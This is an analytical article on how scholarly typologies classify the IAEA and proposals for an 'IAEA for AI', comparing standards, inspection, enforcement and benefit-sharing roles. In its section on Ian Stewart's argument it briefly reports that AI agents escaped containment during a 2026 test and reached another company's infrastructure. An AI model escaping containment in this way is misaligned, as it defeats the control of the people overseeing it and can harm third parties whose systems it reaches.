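# How typologies of international institutions classify an "IAEA for AI", and why they disagree

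## The IAEA, the calls for an AI counterpart, and typologies of institutions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023, politicians, company executives and researchers have called for an "IAEA for AI", an international body for artificial intelligence modelled on the agency. The phrase covers any proposal that names the IAEA as its model, whatever the new body would do. Scholars who sort international institutions into types disagree about where the agency and these proposals belong. Some classify them with bodies that write standards, and some with bodies that enforce rules. Others classify them as monitoring regimes, or as agencies that both spread a technology and guard against its misuse.

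### The agency and its organs

The agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute (1956), came into force on 29 July 1957. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, reports that the agency has 178 member states and describes it as an autonomous organization within the United Nations.

Under the IAEA Statute, every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference approves the budget and the admission of new members, but the 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each world region not represented among the ten, which currently makes 13. The Conference elects the other 22 for two years, following a fixed allocation of seats among regions.

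The third organ is the secretariat, which the Statute calls the "staff". The Board appoints its head, the Director General, for four years with the Conference's approval. Staff members, including the inspectors, may not take instructions from any government.

The agency can also report violations to the UN Security Council. If inspectors find that a state has broken its undertakings, the Director General passes their report to the Board, which calls on the state to put things right and reports the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Only the Security Council can then impose sanctions or authorize military action. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the agency has no authority to act directly. This slightly overstates the limits in the Statute, since the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials, and the Conference can suspend a persistent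 violator's membership rights. These measures hurt a state only if it wants something from the agency.

### Tasks in the Statute, and how the work changed

Article II of the Statute contains two objectives. The agency is to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world", and it is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its own assistance does not further any military purpose. Articles III and XII, with the articles between them, break these objectives down into separate tasks:

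- The agency encourages research on peaceful uses of atomic energy and helps members that ask for assistance with their projects.
- It can take in nuclear material from members that offer it, store it, and supply it to members whose projects need it.
- It collects and circulates scientific information about peaceful uses, and encourages the training and exchange of scientists.
- It sets safety standards to protect health and property, applies them to its own operations and to any that use its materials, and applies them elsewhere when states ask.
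- It runs safeguards, a system of material accounting, reports and inspections, to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

The IAEA's drafters planned for an organization that would hold nuclear material and distribute it. The amount of text their statute devotes to this may surprise readers who know the agency from news reports about inspectors. Article IX, on supply, has ten paragraphs. It covers depots, delivery, and protection against theft and sabotage, and it prohibits storing large amounts of the most sensitive material in any one country or region. The article on staff specifies that the word includes guards.

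As part of that plan, a state that wanted the agency's help with a project had to accept safeguards in the same agreement, and other states could ask for them. The Statute did not require a state that did neither to admit inspectors.

Three later documents did the most to change this. In 1961 the Board adopted the first safeguards document, which turned the outline in the Statute into general procedures, at first only for smaller reactors. In 1968 the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature. It obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whether or not the agency helped supply it. In 1997 the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards. Under it, the state gives the agency more information and opens more places to its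 inspectors, which helps them look for undeclared nuclear activities.

"The IAEA" has meant different things in different decades. At the end of the 1950s it was an adviser and would-be supplier that attached conditions to its help. Once the NPT was in force, it became the auditor of declared material in states that might never have asked it for anything. Since 1997 it has also been better able to search for what states leave out of their declarations. It formally kept its older tasks throughout. Wasil and colleagues observe that in practice one of the agency's main purposes is to verify that states do not build nuclear weapons, which describes the agency today fairly but not the agency in 1957. People who propose an AI body on this model do not always say which version of the agency they mean.

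### How the phrase spread

Academics used the IAEA as a model for AI governance before politicians did. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and found that a significant part of the literature referred to some sort of "IAEA for AI".

Several academic proposals draw on the IAEA in different ways. Nindler proposed an International Enforcement Agency for safe AI research and took its mission almost word for word from Article II of the IAEA Statute, replacing "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence". Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency and suggested learning from the IAEA's Board of Governors, because it oversees the agency's operations continuously while the General Conference meets once a year. Shavit cited the IAEA and the NPT together as a precedent for monitoring the computing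 power that goes into AI systems.

The idea became widely known in spring 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, cofounders of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", as quoted in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but said only member states could create one. TRT World, which reported his remarks, also listed Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, as a supporter. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for an International AI Safety Agency and, according to Maas and Villalobos, named the IAEA and the NPT as models.

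Less than a year later, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in March 2024, judged that the search for a single institution had faded. It predicted a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and jobs, none in charge of the others. But people kept making the comparison with the IAEA. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that Altman often refers to the IAEA when people ask him how to regulate AI, and that CIA director John Ratcliffe has drawn the same comparison. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, brought up the NPT and the IAEA in an interview that appeared in Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll*,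 on the day he and Finland's president launched a joint call for control of the most advanced AI models.

### Typologies, functions and institutional models

A typology is a set of categories into which an author sorts institutions or proposals, and much depends on what the author sorts by. Maas and Villalobos begin with legal form, distinguishing formal organizations founded by a treaty or similar document, treaty secretariats with a narrower mandate, and informal groups such as the G7. The IAEA is easy to classify this way because it is a formal organization with a founding treaty, and an "IAEA for AI" would presumably be another. Authors begin to disagree when they sort institutions by what they do.

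A function is one task that an institution performs. Standard-setting means writing rules or guidelines for states or firms to adopt, whether or not anyone checks that they do. Monitoring means collecting and checking information on whether parties keep their commitments, and is usually called verification when it tests a party's own declarations. Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach or physically preventing one. An institution can perform any of these functions without the others. For example, it may write standards without inspecting anyone, or inspect thoroughly and leave enforcement to others.

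An institutional model is larger. It is a type of institution, defined by a bundle of functions and illustrated by existing bodies. Maas and Villalobos work with seven models, which range from building scientific consensus to distributing benefits or access. For each one they give its functions, the existing institutions that people usually cite, the AI proposals that follow it, and the criticisms. (They use "function" for the purpose or role of a whole model, which is a little broader than a single task.)

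*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* instead starts with four functions as its categories: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and promoting collective security. It then considers which institutions might serve each function, and predicts that there will be several for each.

The difference matters for an agency with many tasks. The same institution can appear under three headings in a list of functions without contradiction, because each entry records only that the institution does this task among others. In a list of models, people tend to expect each institution to appear under one model, so the author must either decide which of its tasks is the defining one or list it more than once and accept that the categories overlap. In their comparative study, Wasil and colleagues instead describe each of five cases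 by its purpose, powers, governance and record of non-compliance, so they don't have to assign the IAEA to a single type. But their approach doesn't give the quick answer that a category provides, which is often why people consult a typology.

A town's fire service shows the difficulty on a small scale. It inspects buildings, puts out fires and teaches safety in schools. One clerk listing public bodies could file it under inspectorates, another under emergency services and a third under public education. All three entries would be accurate. The clerks could agree on all the facts and still differ, because each classifies the service by a different part of its work.

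Suppose a councillor calls for "a fire service for computer networks". Here "fire service" is a precedent name, the name of an existing institution used as shorthand for a proposed one. Some listeners will picture inspectors who check companies' systems, and others a crew that responds when a hospital's computers fail. The clerks who have to file the proposal may well disagree about where it belongs too.

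### The puzzle and three candidate explanations

The IAEA has a published Statute and nearly seventy years of practice, so a lack of information can hardly explain the disagreement about its type. There are at least three other possible explanations.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the proposals are vague. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may not have said which of the IAEA's jobs the new body should do, so anyone classifying it has to guess, and different people guess differently. If this is right, the disagreement should shrink as proposals become more specific.

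The disagreement could also arise because the IAEA fits the categories poorly. It combines several functions that typologies separate, so any single category leaves part of it out. If this is the cause, more detailed proposals would not help much, because a proposal that copied the whole agency would be as hard to classify as the agency itself. Typologies should then disagree about how to classify the IAEA even apart from AI.

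The remaining explanation is that people may invoke the IAEA more to persuade than to describe. Similarly, a councillor who wants support for a new office has a reason to name it after firefighters, whatever the office will do, because most people like them. Those who invoke the IAEA may want to suggest, for example, that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or that states have managed something like this before. If people use the phrase this way, typologists are trying to extract a design from words chosen for their effect, and should look for the phrase's meaning in the argument where it occurs.

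The three explanations can all be true at once, and of different proposals, but testing them requires different evidence. The typologies are the obvious place to start, because the second explanation predicts that they will disagree about the IAEA alone.

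## Where each typology puts the IAEA

Three typologies of institutions from 2023 and 2024 name the IAEA, and each places it in more than one category. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because each typology classifies different parts of the agency's work separately. The rest arises because the typologies put the same part of its work under different headings.

### The categories

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from eight functions, which it divides into two families. The first, research and diffusion, covers supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and distributing access to it. The second, "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", covers setting safety norms and standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and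 controlling inputs such as computing power and data.

They then group the functions into four institutional models and name existing or planned bodies as precedents:

- The Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science.
- The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.
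- The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it. Its precedents are two health partnerships (the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, and the Atomic Development Authority, a plan from the 1940s for an international nuclear monopoly.
- The AI Safety Project would bring researchers together on a large scale, as the physics laboratory CERN does.

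The rulemaking and enforcement family, despite its title, has no function of punishing a breach. Monitoring comes close because it includes issuing certificates and licences, which a body could presumably also refuse, and so does controlling inputs, which could keep dangerous ingredients out of someone's hands. Ho and colleagues bring up penalties when they discuss how to get states to take part. They suggest that states might restrict AI imports from countries the organization has not certified, much as they bar flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. States would then impose the penalty based on the organization's certification decisions.

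In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sort by the purpose of a whole institution. Their seven models are:

1. scientific consensus-building
2. political consensus-building and norm-setting
3. coordination of policy and regulation
4. enforcement of standards or restrictions
5. stabilization and emergency response
6. international joint research
7. distribution of benefits or access

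The work is a literature review, so its "common examples" under each model are mostly institutions that other people invoke. A separate list of "underexplored" examples contains the review's own suggestions. The IAEA appears in both lists, so some of its entries reflect common comparisons in the literature and at least one is a new idea.

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, has the shortest list, with four functions: scientific understanding, standards, benefit sharing and collective security. For each, it explains where the comparison with existing institutions fails.

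### Inspection

All three sets of authors cite the IAEA for its inspections. They don't agree on what inspections belong with.

Ho and colleagues group them with standards. Their summary lists the IAEA between ICAO and FATF as a precedent for a body that mainly sets norms and helps states apply them, so a quick reader would take the agency for a standard-setter. The detailed discussion includes the agency for a different reason. It names FATF, ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union, but not the IAEA, as examples of organizations that set standards and support their implementation.

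Ho and colleagues mention the IAEA when they rank forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. The mildest is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement. FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) go somewhat further, examining whether states have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Detecting and inspecting large data centres would be more intrusive still, and Ho and colleagues call this "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards". They therefore class the agency with standards organizations because of its inspectors.

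This organization could easily be split in two, judging by a table in which Ho and colleagues match each function to the objectives it would serve. For harmonizing regulation, they mark standard-setting and implementation support "yes", and monitoring and control of inputs "no". For managing geopolitical risk, they reverse all four answers. Only the objective of safe development and use draws on all four functions, and there monitoring and control of inputs get only a "maybe". Ho and colleagues call their models idealized and say that the functions could be split in other ways. Someone who split them between these two pairs would place the IAEA under a separate monitoring body, without disputing anything that Ho and colleagues believe about the agency.

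Maas and Villalobos call the IAEA the "most prominent example" of their enforcement model, especially in discussions of monitoring and verification, and single out its Department of Safeguards. The model covers institutions that aim to prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology. It groups inspections with prohibitions, since its mechanisms include bans, export-control lists, licences and registers of key materials as well as monitoring and verification. "Enforcement" is therefore much wider here than imposing consequences or physically stopping a breach, and an institution could qualify just by verifying what others did.

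Klein and Patrick place the IAEA's inspections under collective security. They discuss an "IAEA-type organization" there, alongside export-control groups and crisis-response bodies, and call the agency the model people cite most often for AI's security risks. But they also want the standards function to include ways of verifying compliance, and under that heading they describe ICAO's audits of how states implement its safety and security standards. They seem to classify checks by purpose, putting audits that keep flying safe under standards and inspections that look for diversion to weapons under security.

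### Fuel and access

The typologies differ less on the IAEA as a supplier. Its fuel bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium for member states that have safeguards in place and can't get it any other way. All three papers list the bank under some form of access or benefit sharing, though with different emphases.

Two of the IAEA's instruments appear under Maas and Villalobos's model for distributing benefits. The first is the fuel bank, which attaches conditions to access, as institutions of this type tend to do when someone could misuse what they share. Maas and Villalobos contrast it with Gavi and the Global Fund, which give access without restrictions. The second is the Global Nuclear Safety and Security Network, which passes knowledge from countries with mature nuclear programmes to beginners. It appears in an argument they report from Stafford and Trager, who compare a possible regime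 for AI with the NPT. If one country leads and others are hopelessly behind, both sides can gain from a bargain in which the leader shares technology and the others stop racing. Stafford and Trager think this bargain would need an institution with functions like the network's.

Ho and colleagues mention the fuel bank for a slightly different reason. They group it with the Atomic Development Authority as an example of organizations that "hold and control powerful technologies", emphasizing who keeps the material more than who receives it.

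Klein and Patrick discuss this function at the greatest length and place the whole nuclear bargain under it. Article IV of the NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to helping one another use it, but states get that help only if their safeguards meet IAEA standards. Klein and Patrick also list the agency's own contributions. It launched the Peaceful Uses Initiative in 2010 to raise extra money for projects, and a programme called COMPASS in 2020 to help states implement safeguards. It also runs the fuel bank and the safety and security network. Klein and Patrick therefore treat safeguards as both a security measure and a condition of access.

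States never created the Atomic Development Authority, but it appears under three headings in two typologies. Ho and colleagues list it as a precedent for access. Maas and Villalobos list it under enforcement, as an early plan for controlling a technology worldwide, and again under joint research, as a model for an international monopoly. Because the Authority never operated, the IAEA's long and changing history can't be the only reason people classify nuclear institutions differently.

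### Standards and emergencies

Maas and Villalobos also name the IAEA under coordination of policy and regulation. They list it with ICAO, IMO and FATF as examples that people give of regulatory institutions, but don't say which of the agency's tasks qualifies it. Ho and colleagues give three of these four as precedents for their governance organization, so Maas and Villalobos may well have taken the entry from there. If so, they have put under coordination an agency that was originally chosen as a precedent for its inspections.

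The boundary between the two models is loose, and an inspectorate could fit the coordination model. According to Maas and Villalobos, an institution in that model may regulate a technology in detail, assist states, harmonize their policies or certify industries, and in some cases it may also monitor and enforce compliance.

Klein and Patrick more clearly exclude the IAEA from their models for standards. Their main models are ICAO and IMO, and they also discuss the International Labour Organization, FATF and the body that coordinates internet domain names. The same part of their paper lists the IAEA among several existing agencies that have begun to work on AI in their own fields, which for the IAEA include nuclear science, power, safety, security and verification. This presents the agency as a participant in AI governance without addressing whether a new body should copy it.

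The typologies therefore contradict each other. Ho and colleagues group the IAEA with ICAO and FATF, as do Maas and Villalobos, but Klein and Patrick do not.

Only Maas and Villalobos connect the IAEA with emergencies. They list the procedure in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident under stabilization and emergency response. It is one of their "underexplored" examples, meaning ones they had not found in discussions of AI but thought worth examining. Klein and Patrick also discuss crisis response, but take their examples from finance and public health. Ho and colleagues do not include emergency response among their eight functions.

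### Proposals for an AI agency

Like the IAEA, a proposed AI institution can fit more than one category. Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization. Maas and Villalobos discuss it under coordination, because it would set norms and help states implement them, and again under enforcement, because it could check compliance through self-reporting, monitoring within jurisdictions, or inspections of large data centres.

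Maas and Villalobos also put the International AI Safety Agency that the Elders called for in two categories. They list it under enforcement because the Elders want it to manage powerful technologies "within robust safety protocols", and under distribution of benefits because the Elders also want an institution like the IAEA to make sure that poorer countries share in AI's benefits. These categories correspond to the two objectives in Article II of the IAEA Statute, so a proposal modeled on the whole agency would probably fall under both.

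Maas and Villalobos list other proposals under one heading that could fit more than one. They put Nindler's enforcement agency only under enforcement, though it takes over both objectives of Article II. They also put Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency only under enforcement. It would write safety standards, trace those responsible for "rogue" AI, share information about such systems, and give early notice of emergencies. These functions would also put it under coordination and emergency response.

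The coordination model also includes some proposed bodies with considerable power to punish. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether jurisdictions meet agreed standards. Uncertified jurisdictions would face trade barriers, as would jurisdictions whose supply chains include AI from them. These penalties go well beyond anything the IAEA's Board can impose. Chowdhury proposes a body for generative AI that could require changes to a model or halt its use. Maas and Villalobos put both proposals under coordination but use the IAEA as their leading example of enforcement, so they are evidently not classifying institutions by the strength of their powers.

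The proposals under enforcement also differ widely. At one extreme, Turchin and colleagues describe a UN-backed agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government" in containing AI. Nindler's agency could, in extreme cases, rely on force authorized by the Security Council. The body proposed by OpenAI's founders would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Maas and Villalobos introduce the whole group with the phrase "IAEA for AI", but only parts of it resemble what the IAEA does.

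Klein and Patrick discuss fewer proposals and list each only once. They put the OpenAI founders' proposal, and the Secretary-General's endorsement of it, under collective security. Under benefit sharing, they discuss the nuclear bargain as a precedent but don't connect it with that proposal. A reader could therefore conclude that an "IAEA for AI" is purely a security idea, even though the paper treats the IAEA itself as more than a security body.

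Names are little help in classifying these proposals. Maas and Villalobos review two with nearly the same name and put them in different categories. They list Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organisation, a forum for discussion and soft standards, under political consensus, and Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization, which uses certificates and trade barriers, under coordination.

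### Typologies that sort something else

Some later lists divide AI governance into tasks rather than kinds of institution. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI did this in *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its interim report, launched on 21 December 2023 (UN 2023), centres on seven functions, including scanning the horizon for risks and supporting collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent. In it, the advisory body asked for governance that is "agile, networked, flexible". Klein and Patrick add that the report assumes there will be several institutions but doesn't settle how closely they should be connected. The report also suggests something for technology similar to the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.

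The UN body's final report divides its chapter on global cooperation into common understanding, common ground, common benefits and coherent effort. It discusses institutional models in a separate part at the end. A government could accept the four headings without deciding which agency, if any, to copy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* is a web guide that compares existing initiatives using seven "building blocks": red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, based these partly on the review by Maas and Villalobos. Villalobos leads the institute's work on multilateral governance.

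The change from models to building blocks separates some of what the older categories combined. The old enforcement model is now split, roughly, into red lines, which define what is forbidden, and compliance mechanisms, which cover checking and enforcement. Institutional arrangements, which the older typologies set out to classify, are now one block among seven. The institute's descriptions of the blocks don't mention the IAEA, but the agency would fit at least five of the seven, since it sets safety standards, shares technical knowledge, helps in emergencies, spreads benefits and verifies compliance.

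Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and break them down into risk thresholds, rules, types of agreement and related processes such as auditing and verification. They cite the IAEA as an example when discussing treaties that establish institutions. They cite it again under the governance of AI companies, because its staff visit nuclear facilities to assess safety culture, meaning the priority that people and organizations give to safety. The staff read documents, review procedures and interview employees. This work is very different from accounting for nuclear material, and none of the three earlier typologies classifies the agency on that basis.

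Two typologies can also correctly put the same proposal under different headings, as they do with one under the treaty heading. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes an international AI safety agency that would approve large training runs. Scholefield and colleagues discuss it as a treaty proposal because they classify it by legal form, while Maas and Villalobos discuss it as an enforcement proposal because they classify it by purpose.

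### How much is disagreement, and how much is multiple listing

The placements look like this side by side:

| Typology | What the authors sort | Where the IAEA stands | Where "IAEA for AI" proposals stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Functions, grouped into models for new bodies | Advanced AI Governance Organization (the agency, for its inspections); Frontier AI Collaborative (the fuel bank) | Inspections like the IAEA's would be a task of the Advanced AI Governance Organization |
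| Maas and Villalobos | Existing agencies, parts of agencies, and proposals | Coordination (the agency); enforcement (the agency, especially its Department of Safeguards); emergency response (the 1986 notification procedure); benefits (the fuel bank and the knowledge network) | Mostly enforcement; Ho and colleagues' organization also under coordination, the Elders' agency also under benefits |
| Klein and Patrick | Functions, with agencies and treaties as models for each | Collective security (the agency); benefit sharing (the NPT bargain, the fuel bank and assistance programmes) | Collective security |
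| Scholefield and colleagues | Types of agreement, rules and processes | Treaties (the agency); governance of companies (safety-culture visits) | Treaties, with the IAEA as an example of the kind of institution they could create |
| Future of Life Institute | Components of a governance regime | Not named in the descriptions of the blocks | Not named in the descriptions of the blocks |

The first three rows are the most comparable, because Ho and colleagues, Maas and Villalobos, and Klein and Patrick all use existing institutions as models for new ones. Ho and colleagues list the IAEA twice, Maas and Villalobos four times, and Klein and Patrick twice, for a total of eight listings. If each typology listed the agency only once, there would be three, so five of the eight come from multiple listing.

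The reasons for the placements differ less than the headings do. Six of the eight placements concern inspection or access to nuclear material and know-how, and all three papers list the IAEA for both. The other two are Maas and Villalobos's coordination and emergency entries. The emergency entry doesn't contradict the other two papers, since they don't use the 1986 convention.

The remaining disagreement between typologies is fairly small and mostly about inspection. Ho and colleagues group inspection with standards, Maas and Villalobos with bans and export controls, and Klein and Patrick with the prevention of war and catastrophe. The dispute about whether the IAEA belongs with ICAO and FATF is largely the same one. The agency belongs with them if inspection is a way of making standards work, but not if it is a way of keeping weapons from spreading.

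The count is rough because it treats a passing mention in a list as equal to several pages of discussion, and the fuel bank as equal to the whole agency. The three typologies also aren't independent. Maas and Villalobos reviewed the paper by Ho and colleagues, and Klein and Patrick say they consolidated functions from current proposals. Gavi, the Global Fund and the fuel bank appear together in all three, which suggests shared sources at least as much as three separate judgements. So the agreement about access may be weaker evidence than it looks. The multiple listings are more reliable evidence, because each occurs within one paper and doesn't depend on a comparison with another.

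Maas and Villalobos ask whether AI might need "hybrid" institutions with a dual mandate, like the IAEA with its two objectives. They suggest several combinations for further research, including a regulator joined to a verification body, and non-proliferation and export controls joined to control over access. They clearly expected real institutions to cross the boundaries between their models, so the overlaps don't look like carelessness. All three typologies were designed with AI in mind, though, so they can't show how people with no interest in AI would classify the agency.

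### What later papers leave out

When a typology lists an institution under several models, other people's summaries tend to keep only one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) argues for a multilateral body like the IAEA to oversee the computing hardware that AI runs on. It reports that Maas and Villalobos found seven institutional models and names three of them: enforcement, coordination and scientific consensus-building. It describes the IAEA as one of the most recurrent examples in the enforcement model. That is correct, but the paper leaves out that Maas and Villalobos also list the agency under coordination, emergency response and benefits. The coordination omission is the most surprising, since the paper mentions that model in the same sentence.

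His summary of Klein and Patrick is selective in the other direction. Gomes cites them for the NPT's conditional access to nuclear technology but doesn't mention their long discussion of an "IAEA-type organization" under collective security. Most of their doubts about the model appear there. They point out, for example, that AI spreads more easily than nuclear material and that private companies lead its development. Gomes raises similar limits himself, so the omission weakens his argument only slightly.

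Maas and Villalobos list the IAEA for both inspection and access, and so do Klein and Patrick. Gomes says nothing false about either work, but he keeps only one heading from each, which makes them appear to disagree. In his account, Maas and Villalobos appear to regard the IAEA as an enforcer, and Klein and Patrick appear to regard it as a provider of conditional access.

Ho and colleagues' paper has also lost detail in summary. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, briefly summarizes both 2023 typologies but doesn't say where either places the IAEA. In his summary, the body that Ho and colleagues propose for governance would "set governance norms and standards". This omits the body's possible monitoring role, which was the reason they compared it with the IAEA. Someone who combined the two summaries would have one label for each of the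 three typologies: standards for Ho and colleagues, enforcement for Maas and Villalobos, and access for Klein and Patrick.

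## The view that it is a standards and governance organization

Ho and colleagues compared the IAEA with ICAO and FATF mainly because of its inspections. A better reason to group them is that all three write international standards, help national authorities apply them, and review how well those authorities do it. None of them licenses the industry it deals with. They work mostly through the national authorities that certify airlines, supervise banks and license nuclear power stations. An "IAEA for AI" in this sense would write safety rules, advise national AI regulators, and tell governments where their regulation falls short.

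Some people who bring up the IAEA seem to have a standards and governance organization in mind. A 2023 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the IAEA a "regulating agency" and looks to it for lessons that could spare AI regulators the decades of back and forth that nuclear regulation went through.

### Safety standards and when they bind

The IAEA publishes safety principles, requirements and recommendations. According to *AI relevant regulation IAEA*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, states are responsible for the safety of their own nuclear facilities and can manage it however they wish. The IAEA's standards are recommended practice, which many states choose to follow.

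The IAEA's safety standards are binding in the agency's own operations, in projects it supplies, and where a state has asked the agency to apply them. A state can also write them into its own law, and that law then binds the operator. The Statute does not require a state to follow the standards if it receives nothing from the agency and has not asked it to apply them.

The IAEA combines standards with inspection in the projects it assists. Article XII of its Statute allows it to require health and safety measures in these projects, and to send inspectors who check both those measures and the promise not to use the project for military purposes. If the IAEA had become the large supplier the Statute's drafters planned, it would probably look much more like a safety regulator today.

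The IAEA plays a similar role in protection against theft and sabotage. *AI Nuclear Security and the International Legal Framework* (2025), from the Vienna disarmament and non-proliferation centre VCDNP, treats the agency's contribution as guidance and discusses it separately from the conventions that states sign.

The lack of legal force doesn't disqualify the agency from this category. Ho and colleagues point out that many states adopt FATF's standards without being full members, because they think the standards are in their own interest.

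### Advisory missions and Stewart's argument

The IAEA also reviews national regulation. Its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends missions on the security of nuclear material and facilities. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos describe these missions as ones in which the agency, as an independent third party, assesses whether a country that wants a nuclear programme has its regulation ready.

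Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, thinks these missions offer AI a better lesson than safeguards do. His article *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) responded within three weeks to the proposal by OpenAI's founders. He accepts that safeguards give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons, but objects, in Maas and Villalobos's summary, that AI systems can't be safeguarded in the same way. Reviewing a regulator is easier to apply to AI because reviewers can examine its laws, staff and procedures whatever the technology, while safeguards inspectors need something to count.

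Stewart also argues that states built up nuclear safeguards because they agreed that the threat was real and roughly agreed on what it was. In June 2023 he saw no established, credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and he did not expect states to act together until they agreed on how that could happen.

Both arguments have weakened somewhat. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) accepts that a finished model is intangible software but points out that training one takes huge amounts of equipment and energy, which outsiders can monitor. He acknowledges that this holds only as long as the most capable models keep needing so much computing power. The threat has also become more concrete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel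 on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports.

The case for advisory missions still holds after these changes, because a country with weak AI regulation could benefit from an outside review whether or not anyone can inspect its data centres. It's odd that Stewart presents his argument as one against "the IAEA model", since the IAEA runs the missions he recommends. He evidently means safeguards, so even someone who prefers the agency's advisory work associates its name with inspections.

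### Harmonizing first, monitoring perhaps

Ho and colleagues give their Advanced AI Governance Organization two objectives, and say that the emphasis should depend on the problem.

Their first objective is to spread and harmonize regulation. International standards would save each national regulator from working out the necessary safety rules alone. They would also put some pressure on states to adopt those rules, and make later international agreements easier to negotiate. Differences between national rules would cause less friction at borders. Poorer or less experienced states would get help meeting the standards, which could matter a great deal if other countries began to withhold powerful AI from places with inadequate regulation.

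The second objective is monitoring, which Ho and colleagues say may become necessary where states have incentives to undercut each other's commitments. They also warn that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. An organization that began with standards and advice could therefore do useful work before its members had settled whether to accept inspections.

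Standard-setting tends to be slow, especially when many countries take part, and AI changes quickly. Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert bodies, or starting with a smaller group of states when a risk is urgent. They also expect difficulty deciding which systems to cover, since a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be widely available.

### Certifying states instead of firms

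A more developed plan of this kind comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, and never individual firms or AI projects. The plan works roughly as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, which means all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.
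2. Each state puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the firms.
3. The IAIO examines the state's regulatory system and decides whether to certify it.
4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

International penalties often fail because each state would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

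Trager and colleagues model the IAIO on ICAO, IMO and FATF, and contrast it with an organization modelled on the IAEA. Under their plan, domestic regulators would deal with the firms, so governments with leading AI companies would have less reason to fear that international staff might spread industrial secrets. Domestic regulators could also respond quickly when a firm broke the rules.

This contrast makes it harder to group the IAEA with ICAO and FATF. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same year, yet one lists the three organizations together as precedents and the other separates the IAEA from the rest. Each paper has more than ten authors, so different people may have written the two comparisons. But the comparisons are compatible, because the first groups organizations that make rules and check compliance, while the second divides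 them by who visits the firms.

Belfield makes the same distinction when he compares the IAIO with an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. The IAIO would monitor jurisdictions, while the IAEA-type agency would monitor firms and facilities, such as large clusters of chips, and might carry out inspections itself. He calls the difference "more of a spectrum" than a strict division, and several examples support this. ICAO and FATF sometimes check whether states enforce their rules as well as whether they have them. Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor firms directly as a service for states that wanted it. The IAEA itself works at both ends of the spectrum, since it inspects facilities under safeguards and reviews national regulation through its advisory missions.

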